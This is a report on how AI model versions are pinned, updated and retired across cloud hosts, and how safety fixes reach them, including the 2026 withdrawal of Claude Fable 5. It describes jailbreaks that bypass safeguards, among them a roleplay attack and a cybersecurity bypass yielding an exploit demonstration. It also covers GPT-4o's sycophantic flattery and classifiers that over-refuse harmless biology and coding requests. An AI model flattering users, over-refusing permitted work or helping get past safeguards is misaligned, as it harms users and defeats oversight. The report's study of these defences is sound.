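Some arrangements look like pins but don't meet the definition, most clearly preview models. Microsoft may change a preview's weights, runtime or interface. When it retires a preview, it gives at least 30 days' notice, then either ends the service or moves every deployment to a newer preview or the finished model. Customers can choose a preview version, but they can't opt out of these changes.

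Microsoft applies the preview label to more than experimental models. In June 2026, its Foundry retirement schedule listed every Claude model as a preview, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had been available on Foundry since February. Anthropic runs those models and may well have kept each one's weights fixed, but Microsoft's promise for generally available models did not cover them.

A dated model name does not guarantee a pinned version either. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. On its developer API, it also redirected the previous preview's name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the new model. Developers complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum, that they had received no notice. One posted the data returned when his software requested the March model, and the "model_version" field listed the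 May one.

The interface stayed the same, but developers reported large changes in behaviour. One said that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another, in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, got his document-search software working again by raising the output limit from 8,192 to about 32,000 tokens. Most people in the thread thought the May model was worse, although one found that it followed instructions well and wrote better. The thread is much better evidence that the redirect happened than it is of the model's overall quality, for which it is weak evidence because people who are happy with an update rarely join a complaint thread.

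The developers also disagreed about what Google owed them. The thread's author argued that a date in a model's name marks a fixed snapshot, which researchers need to repeat their tests. He cited the coding benchmark Aider, whose team had found an error in its cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun the test. Others replied that Google had warned developers that previews could change without notice.

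Google acted within its stated terms, but the author had the better argument about the name. A company can withdraw a preview without making its name misleading by letting requests for it fail. Developers then know immediately that the March model is gone. Redirecting those requests to the May model keeps software running but makes every test result recorded under the March name uncertain. One developer in the thread said he would rather have the outage than spend hours working out why his app was behaving differently.

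The redirect may not have applied to every model name or platform. A forum user in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping* (2025) requested the model under a free experimental name on 7 May and still got the March version. According to a reply, Google had redirected only the paid preview. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) wrote that the March model also remained available through Google Cloud's Vertex API. Google did not confirm this in the thread, but if it was true, cloud customers kept a model that developers on Google's own API had lost.

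Google gave customers more warning before the next change. In early June, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) announced that Google would retire the May preview on 19 June. Google seems to have redirected that name to a different model too, since a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated* confirmed that requests for the May preview now went to gemini-2.5-pro.

### Fine-tuned models that outlive their base

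Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples, such as an insurer's past claims letters. This produces a customised copy of a base snapshot that other customers use unmodified. Fine-tuning complicates the definition of pinning because the base snapshot and the customised copy can retire at different times.

On Azure, the copy can last much longer. Microsoft scheduled the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to retire on 1 October 2026, but it lets customers run fine-tuned copies until 1 October 2027. GPT-5.1, Microsoft's replacement for the base model, is due to retire in May 2027, so a fine-tuned GPT-4o can outlast the newer model.

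Existing customers can create new fine-tuned copies after the base model is retired. In the January notice, Microsoft planned to stop fine-tuning these GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026. It later postponed the end of training for the August version to no earlier than April 2027, for existing customers only.

AWS ties the lifecycle of customised models more closely to that of their base model. Once the base model enters the Legacy state, AWS allows no new fine-tuning. Customers can keep existing custom deployments and create new shared-capacity deployments of models they have already customised, but AWS tells them to finish migrating before the base model reaches end of life.

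A fine-tuned model still counts as pinned, since the customer stays on one set of customised weights. The base model's retirement date is a poor guide to how long those weights will remain in use. To find out when the last copy of a flawed snapshot will go out of service, one must also check the retirement schedule for fine-tuned models.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

The best-known early attempt to measure how much behaviour changes between model versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%.

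Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these results did not show a loss of ability. Every number in the first version of the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The June snapshot tended to answer "not prime". Chen and his colleagues later added an equal number of non-primes, and on that test accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve. In the programming test, the June snapshot had started adding formatting marks around its code, and Chen's team counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

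The criticism is right about ability, but the formatting result still matters to a business with a pinned model. If its software passes the model's answers directly to another program, a few extra characters can stop the whole process. Because the study compared two dated snapshots, it is evidence of what changes when a customer moves between versions, but it doesn't show that either snapshot changed while in use.

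Later researchers turned to regression testing, which software engineers use to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner argued in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that the usual methods need changing for language models, because a question may have several acceptable answers, the same model may answer differently on a second attempt, and a prompt tuned to one version may work badly with the next. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence of a regression. The insurer would do better to run each claims question several times and compare failure rates between versions.

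An average score can also rise while some answers get worse. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple studied "negative flips", cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. If a new model fixes 80 of the insurer's test questions and breaks 30, the total improves by 50, but 30 kinds of policyholder get worse answers than before. The insurer needs to look at those 30 before it upgrades.

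Microsoft now gives its customers similar advice. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends testing both the model's behaviour and the application's interface before an upgrade. The interface test would have caught Nijenhuis's max_tokens error, but only the behaviour test is likely to catch a change that produces no error.

These tests need to include safety, because a newer snapshot can be harder to misuse even if it is worse for a product. Chen and his colleagues also tried a well-known jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral character. Under this attack, the March snapshot of GPT-4 answered 78% of their sensitive questions, and the June snapshot answered 31%. A company that tested only its programming tasks in 2023 would have seen a good reason to stay on the March snapshot without learning that it was much easier to jailbreak.

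## Kinds of safety fix and how each reaches a hosted copy

A safety fix can change the model's weights, a safety classifier, a content filter, a system prompt, the serving software or a customer's access to the service. What it changes largely determines who has to act and whether a customer pinned to one snapshot benefits without moving to a new one.

### Where companies make repairs

The most thorough fix is to train the model further so that it refuses requests it used to answer. This produces a new snapshot that behaves better wherever it runs. It is usually the slowest fix to reach customers, because the developer has to train the snapshot, the host has to install it and the customer usually has to switch to it.

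Customers who call a model through an alias get a fix without changing anything, because the operator points the alias at the repaired snapshot. The operator can also point the alias back at an older snapshot if an update turns out badly.

Because a safety classifier runs outside the main model, one update can protect an old snapshot as well as the latest one. Customers don't have to test new weights or change their code. Very old models may not get these updates, though. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that "will no longer receive updates", and it is unclear from the definition whether that includes classifier updates. No model on its current list is marked as legacy, so the wording has no practical effect yet.

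A host's content filter can cover models from several developers, but only on that host's cloud. If Microsoft updates Azure's filter to catch a new attack on a GPT model, customers who use the same model through Bedrock don't get the update. Azure customers can also adjust the filter on their own deployments, so a stricter default may not apply to a customer who has chosen a looser setting.

A developer can change a system prompt quickly, but the change reaches few hosted copies of the model. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, and xAI writes the one for its Grok chatbot. Businesses that buy the same models through an API write their own system prompts, so they get the change only if the developer publishes it and they copy it in.

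Faults in serving software can make a model's answers worse even when its weights are fine. In August 2025, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, which degraded the answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company began deploying a fix on 4 September. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Google Cloud by 16 September, and it reached Bedrock last. Customers didn't have to do anything on any of these platforms. The fault affected quality, but a safety fix to the serving software would probably reach customers the same way.

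Operators can also suspend a customer's account instead of changing the model. This stops that customer immediately, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. The suspended customer may also try to reach the model another way, since AWS closing a Bedrock account doesn't close an account with Anthropic or Google.

| Fix | Who must act | Must the customer migrate? | What companies have said | What follows by inference |
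|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights in a new snapshot | Developer, host and usually the customer | Yes, unless the customer uses an alias or automatic upgrades | Microsoft fixes the weights of generally available models and never upgrades provisioned deployments automatically. AWS moves no Bedrock customer automatically. | A pinned copy keeps the flaw until the customer moves or the version retires. |
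| Updated safety classifier | Developer, plus the host on a host-operated route | No | Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier without releasing a new model. | The update can cover pinned and provisioned copies. Its arrival on Bedrock and Google's managed route depends on the host. |
| Changed content filter | Host, or the customer for its own settings | No | AWS and Microsoft both run their own filters on their clouds. | The change covers old and new snapshots on one cloud, except where a customer's settings override it. |
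| Changed system prompt | Developer in its own app, customer on an API | No | OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce sycophancy in April 2025. | The repair doesn't reach copies on a cloud unless customers add it themselves. |
| Repaired serving software | Route operator, sometimes with the developer | No | Microsoft patches the runtime under fixed weights. Anthropic's 2025 routing fix reached Bedrock after its own platform. | Pinned and provisioned copies get the repair when the operator installs it. |
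| Action against an account | Route operator | No | AWS can suspend Bedrock customers who break its rules. | The action covers every model the account uses on that route and none elsewhere. |

### Fix lag

Fix lag is the time between the discovery of a safety problem and the moment a given deployment is protected from it:

fix lag = time to build the fix + time for the operator to install it + time for the customer to migrate, where migration is needed

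The last term is zero for a classifier, a filter or a serving repair, but for a new snapshot it can be much larger than the other two combined. The formula leaves out any time before the flaw was discovered, when attackers may already have been using it.

Azure's lifecycle shows how long migration can take. Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and closes it to new customers after 12. Suppose version A of a model launches in month 0, and in month 6 a researcher finds a jailbreak that the developer can fix only by retraining. The developer takes two months to build version B, and Microsoft offers it in Global Standard on the day of its release, in month 8, and makes it the default in month 9.

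| Deployment of version A | When it is protected | Fix lag |
|---|---|---|
| Global Standard, and the customer tests version B for a month and then moves | Month 9 | 3 months |
| OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable | By about month 9.5 | Up to 3.5 months |
| OnceCurrentVersionExpired | Around month 18 | About 12 months |
| NoAutoUpgrade, and the customer does nothing | Month 18, when the deployment stops working | 12 months |
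| Regional provisioned capacity, where version B arrives 30 days before retirement | Month 17 at the earliest | At least 11 months |
| Fine-tuned copy that runs for a year after version A retires | Month 30 | 24 months |

The fix lag ranges from three months to two years, even though the developer and host do the same work in every row. A customer that never changes the upgrade setting keeps the default, OnceCurrentVersionExpired, and is exposed for about a year. The fine-tuned copy in the last row follows Microsoft's schedule for OpenAI's o4-mini, under which fine-tuned copies can run for a year after training on the base model ends.

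Better monitoring wouldn't remove the delay for provisioned customers. A customer with reserved regional capacity may know about the jailbreak in month 6 and want version B in month 8, but be unable to get it in its region until month 17. It could move to a global deployment sooner if its rules allow Azure to process its data outside the region.

The early-upgrade setting works this well only if the fix comes as a new version of the same model. If the fix comes in a different model, as with the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, Microsoft normally chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. In this example, an automatic upgrade would be unlikely before month 14, so the fix lag would probably be at least eight months, even for customers who asked to upgrade early.

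New customers can also keep deploying version A until month 12, six months after the discovery, so the number of exposed products could rise after everyone involved knows about the flaw. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, but it doesn't commit to doing so for any particular kind of flaw.

All of these figures assume that nobody finds a faster repair in another layer. If Microsoft could block the jailbreak with its content filter in three weeks, the first five deployments in the table would be protected in month 7 while still running version A. The weights would still contain the flaw, and an attacker who got past the filter could use it again. But the company would have time to test version B properly.

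### Retraining classifiers on new attacks

Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so developers have an incentive to make classifiers they can retrain quickly. Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues studied this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They assumed that a developer would never block every attack in advance, but could watch for new ones and respond after seeing a few examples.

The method starts with one successful jailbreak. A language model writes many variations of it, applying the same trick to different harmful requests, and the developer trains a small guard model on these variations and on ordinary conversations. After one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Against variants that differed more from the examples, the factor was about 15. Attackers adapt, so a classifier trained on last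 week's jailbreak may do much less against one altered to avoid it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separates permitted content from forbidden content. A language model then used those rules to generate training examples for the classifiers, including disguised and translated ones. To cover a new kind of threat, the team could edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without waiting to collect thousands of real attacks.

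In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. A service that handles a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them, mostly from people who had asked for nothing dangerous. An earlier prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused far too many harmless questions for Anthropic to use it.

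The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A simple check screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power, which keeps total computation down. The system also looks at questions and answers together, which makes it harder to hide a harmful request by splitting it up. The earlier system's figure was an increase in refusals and this one is a total, so the two aren't directly comparable, but ordinary users are clearly refused less often than before.

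The newer design could make updates harder to deliver to a partner's cloud. It includes linear probes, simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity as it generates text. Probes need access to the software that runs the weights, so AWS would have to install each new one on Bedrock. A separate classifier that reads only the text would be easier to replace.

Retraining time is therefore only part of a classifier's fix lag. Developers also have to check that the new classifier doesn't block too much, and this can take longer than the training. In an emergency, they have a reason to accept more false alarms for a while and reduce them later. Anthropic made a similar choice when it released Fable 5.

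### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned at the June launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average across all topics, but Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained.

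Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons that they could not get elsewhere. It also found dangerous questions hard to separate from ordinary ones. For example, researchers grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with a crude one.

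When the classifier detected a biology request, Anthropic's products sent it to a less capable "fallback" model. This was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and Claude Opus 5 by August, so the quality of answers to blocked requests could change even when Fable 5 did not. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that software calling the API got a refusal instead, unless the developer had enabled fallback. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw about 8% of its tasks fall back to Opus 4.8. This suggests that businesses doing technical work met the safeguards more often than Anthropic's average user, though it isn't a false-alarm rate, because the tasks don't resemble ordinary use.

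Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task after a benign request. An insurer using Fable 5 to read injury claims could have had a session stop in the same way over a routine medical report.

Anthropic announced the repair on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulting internal and outside experts. It had then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content and research that could be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

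The effect of the 85% reduction in fallbacks depends on how common they were. If 20 sessions in every thousand had triggered the biology classifier before the update, about three would afterwards. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, and an outsider would need that number to judge the update's effect on safety. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a drug company can't use Fable 5 for much of its research. Through a verification programme, Anthropic offers professionals in those fields more permissive safeguards on other models.

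This update loosened a safeguard, but Anthropic could use the same steps to tighten one. Pinning claude-fable-5 doesn't prevent either kind of change.

The main text of Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry. Anthropic could install the new classifier itself on Foundry and the other routes it operates. AWS's descriptions of Fable 5 and of its own abuse detection imply that developers' classifiers, or equivalents that AWS runs for them, also protect models on Bedrock, but it is unclear how soon updates reach Bedrock.

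Bedrock customers probably got the biology update, because Amazon and Anthropic both had a commercial reason to stop the model from refusing harmless medical questions. If the update came late, those customers had a stricter model for longer, which was inconvenient but not dangerous. A late update that tightened the classifier would leave them exposed to an attack that no longer worked on Anthropic's own API.

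Developers can also update a host's safeguards by releasing a new model. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure matches August's and probably reflects the same improvement. A Bedrock customer who moved to Fable 5.1 would presumably have received its safeguards, even if AWS had never updated the ones on Fable 5.

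### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, the fix reached some copies of the model and was irrelevant to others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model in ChatGPT flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI treated this as a safety concern because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

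OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

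OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full fix therefore arrived about two days after OpenAI recognised the problem, though the prompt change gave partial protection within hours.

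OpenAI could move this fast because the fix already existed and required no training, the company ran the service itself, and ChatGPT users had no version to migrate. The same was true in June 2025, when OpenAI's monitoring detected more content flags after an update to o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company rolled back that snapshot less than a week after deploying it.

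OpenAI's API offered GPT-4o under several names. One, chatgpt-4o-latest, was an alias for the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists no dated snapshot under it, so developers could not pin a version of it. Willison (2025) complained in March that OpenAI's release notes for a significant update to the model amounted to a single tweet, and after the rollback OpenAI admitted that its notes on the April update had not been detailed enough.

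The alias probably received both the sycophantic model and the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. This isn't certain, because OpenAI mentioned the API when announcing its March update but not its April one, and its account of the failure is about ChatGPT. The Sunday night change to the system prompt probably didn't help API customers, since they write their own prompts.

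According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, the ordinary API name, gpt-4o, pointed to the older August 2024 snapshot while OpenAI was still preparing a dated model with the newer improvements.

Azure customers were almost certainly unaffected. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* listed three versions of GPT-4o in mid-April 2025, dated May, August and November 2024, and no equivalent of chatgpt-4o-latest.

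| Copy of GPT-4o | April 2025 update | Rollback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Received it on 24–25 April | Received it on 28–29 April | OpenAI's account |
| chatgpt-4o-latest on OpenAI's API | Probably received it | Probably received it | The alias followed ChatGPT |
| gpt-4o on OpenAI's API | Did not receive it | Did not need it | The name pointed to the August 2024 snapshot |
| gpt-4o on Azure | Did not receive it | Did not need it | Microsoft listed only 2024 versions |

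Version pinning and slow cloud releases protected customers in this case because the newest version was the harmful one. A customer on a dated snapshot never received the sycophantic update, but also missed the other changes OpenAI had made to ChatGPT's model since November, whatever their effect on safety.

The gap between ChatGPT's model and Azure has since narrowed. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), but it offers a successor alias. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* warns that the snapshot behind the new alias will change regularly and recommends a different model for production use. Azure now sells a version too, which Microsoft's *gpt-chat-latest* lists as version 2026-06-24. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to OpenAI's alias on the same date.

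A bad update to ChatGPT could therefore reach Azure today through a model that Microsoft labels a preview, and the rollback might take longer than it did in 2025. OpenAI updated its alias again on 7 October 2026, but an Azure deployment of the June version would not get those changes until Microsoft added a newer version and moved customers to it. Microsoft's usual notice period for previews could add to the delay, unless the company shortened the notice in an emergency.

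### Grok's prompts and DeepSeek's weights

xAI repaired Grok several times in 2025 by changing its instructions. In May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt and started publishing its prompts. After the pro-Hitler posts in July, the company again blamed instructions that it had added to the bot's software, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. It removed them.

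Neither repair would have mattered to a business using Grok 3 on Azure, because its copy shouldn't have had the faulty instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, the July posts were also weaker evidence of a fault in the model's weights than they appeared at the time.

xAI made a smaller fix to Grok 4 after users noticed that, when asked for its own opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. xAI explained in July that the model had identified xAI as its maker and tried to align its answer with the company's views. The company changed the prompt to discourage this. But no bad instruction had caused the habit, so it probably came from training. A customer who gave the same weights a search tool could therefore have seen the same behavior without getting the new prompt.

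xAI may have retrained Grok 4 before the model became generally available on Azure. If it had not, Azure customers would have needed to write an equivalent instruction themselves.

Microsoft could go further with DeepSeek-R1 and change the weights, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model in January 2025 for anyone to download and modify. Microsoft added it to Azure later that month. In April, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a version it had trained further to answer questions that DeepSeek's model avoided, such as those about Chinese politics, and to produce less harmful content. The training data included about 110,000 safety examples and 350,000 examples on subjects where people had reported bias.

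A host can't normally retrain a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because that requires both the developer's permission and the means to train the weights. With an open model, the host can build and install the fix without waiting for the developer. Customers may still have to migrate. Microsoft gave the retrained model a new name, so a business with a DeepSeek-R1 deployment had to switch to MAI-DS-R1 to get the fix.

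It is not entirely clear which model Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, meant when he told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company had gone inside DeepSeek's model and changed it to remove harmful side effects. When TechCrunch asked for details, Microsoft referred it back to Smith's remarks. If he meant MAI-DS-R1, customers who stayed on DeepSeek-R1 kept the original weights. If he meant the ordinary Azure model, Microsoft had altered the weights while still offering the model under DeepSeek's name, and customers who compared it with the downloadable original would have been testing two different models.

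## Emergency withdrawal and the Claude Fable 5 case

A company with no fix ready can withdraw a model, meaning it stops serving the model to some or all customers. This protects every copy the company controls, including pinned ones, as soon as the operator switches the model off. It requires no further model training, and customers don't have to migrate first. But they need another model to keep their products working, and harmless users lose access along with attackers.

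A rollback, like OpenAI's in April 2025, is milder than a withdrawal because customers get an older version back under the same name. Anthropic could not roll back Claude Fable 5 when it withdrew the model in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because there was no earlier public version. Customers had to switch to a less capable model.

### Who can withdraw a model

Microsoft normally gives Azure customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a generally available model. If it finds a security or compliance problem, it can carry out an "emergency retirement" with less notice. It sets no minimum notice for these retirements and doesn't say whether a jailbreak would count as a security problem.

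AWS has no equivalent clause in its lifecycle policy for models launched on Bedrock since September 2026. Most of these models get six months' notice, and some get 45 days. The only safety or compliance exception is for GPT-6.1 Sol, for which AWS follows OpenAI's terms and offers no minimum availability period of its own. An insurer that built its claims assistant on GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore lose the model early because of a decision at OpenAI, even though AWS runs it.

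Customers of other Bedrock models can't count on the clause's absence to protect them. AWS cut off Fable 5, which predates the policy, within hours of a government order. Lifecycle dates show when to expect an ordinary retirement, but they don't guarantee that a model will stay available until then.

A developer's power to withdraw a model depends on how customers access it. Anthropic can switch off a model itself on its own API, on Foundry and on the other access routes it operates, but on Bedrock it has to ask AWS. A government can order either company to act, as the US government did in June 2026.

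### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version without the same safety classifiers. Microsoft and AWS offered Fable 5 the same day, and Gerstenhaber (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5* that Google Cloud did too.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under US export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens.

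The directive didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic suspended both for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Such checks are even harder when models are sold through a cloud platform. AWS knows which company holds an account, but it doesn't normally know the nationality of each employee or policyholder who uses that company's software. In its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

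Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 00:50 UTC on 13 June, about three and a half hours after it received the order, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later. The notice, as copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), said that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions.

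The order to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock therefore passed from the government to Anthropic and then to AWS. Neither notice includes the time when requests began to fail, so the 36 minutes are only a rough guide to the extra delay on Bedrock. Even the four hours from the order to AWS's notice are far shorter than the months a pinned customer can take to receive new weights.

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products also had to react. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June and kept the other Claude models running. *2026-06-13* (GitLab, 2026), an incident record from a rival developer platform, reports that users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error and that failed requests piled up in the services behind it. GitLab's engineers fixed this by removing the model from the product, and users had to pick another one by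 hand.

A business can prepare for this by choosing a second model in advance and writing its software to switch when the first one fails. The insurer would have to test its claims questions on both. Azure's automatic upgrades might not help, because they move customers to a replacement that Microsoft has selected, and an emergency may leave no time to select one.

Google Cloud seems to have said the least in public. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) listed the model's launch on 9 June but not its suspension. Anthropic's statement covered all its customers, so Google Cloud almost certainly withdrew the model too, but a customer who followed only the release notes wouldn't have known.

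### What Amazon's researchers found

The government's letter gave no details of its national security concern, so most of what is public about the dispute comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells the model through its cloud. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

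Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If those findings are right, an attacker who used the jailbreak could have got the same results from cheaper models.

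Officials still had reason to worry. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. A prompt that gets past them on an easy task might also work on a hard one, and officials who learned of the bypass within days of the launch may not have known which other tasks it would work on. The government didn't publish this argument, but it fits the known facts.

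Anthropic objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behaviour, and that if governments recalled everyone's models over such jailbreaks, all new releases would stop. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be set out in law and based on technical facts.

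Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak method, because neither company has published a test of that method on vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic does maintain that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, though this is Anthropic's account of the government's view.

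Anthropic was probably too generous in describing the jailbreak's results as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In July, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers use:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a vulnerability that other tools can already find | Allow many requests and block a large share |
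| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the third row, which supports Anthropic's account. The exploit demonstration seems to fit the second row better, because Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop it, even though a much weaker model could have written the same code.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how much this jailbreak helped attackers. It doesn't settle whether a brief suspension while officials checked was reasonable, since Anthropic published its detailed comparison only after the order had been in force for more than two weeks.

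### A new classifier in eighteen days

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, and reports that it blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers one technique and may not hold for altered versions of it. Anthropic also didn't publish how many attempts it tested.

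The classifier made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming because it blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only those requests and not the dangerous ones. Fable 5 has a wider margin than any earlier model had, and Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported so far fall within it.

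When the hosting company Vercel restored access to Claude Fable 5, it told customers that the model was the same as in June and that only the safety classifiers had changed (Zheng, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*). Anthropic's own products still sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but Vercel advised its customers to set up their own fallback model.

Some users still felt the restored model was worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days they complained of more restricted coding and of refusals on basic biology questions. Pinning claude-fable-5 didn't protect users from the coding change. The biology refusals had begun at the June launch, and Anthropic didn't loosen the classifier behind them until August.

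On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5, the less protected model, to return for a set of US organisations, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. This order makes sense if limiting who can use a model serves the same purpose as a classifier, since the government could review a short list of organisations but not everyone who might buy Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to MarketScale, citing CNBC. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government testing. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) concluded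 that the model was restored because of the promise of early access.

Anthropic described some of these commitments as a continuation of work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the promises and the classifier each mattered. The 18 days included government review and negotiation as well as engineering, so cloud customers waiting for the model couldn't have estimated the date from the time it takes to retrain a classifier.

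### The return to the clouds

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return the next day on its own platform, in its chat app and in its coding and office tools. For AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry, it promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible".

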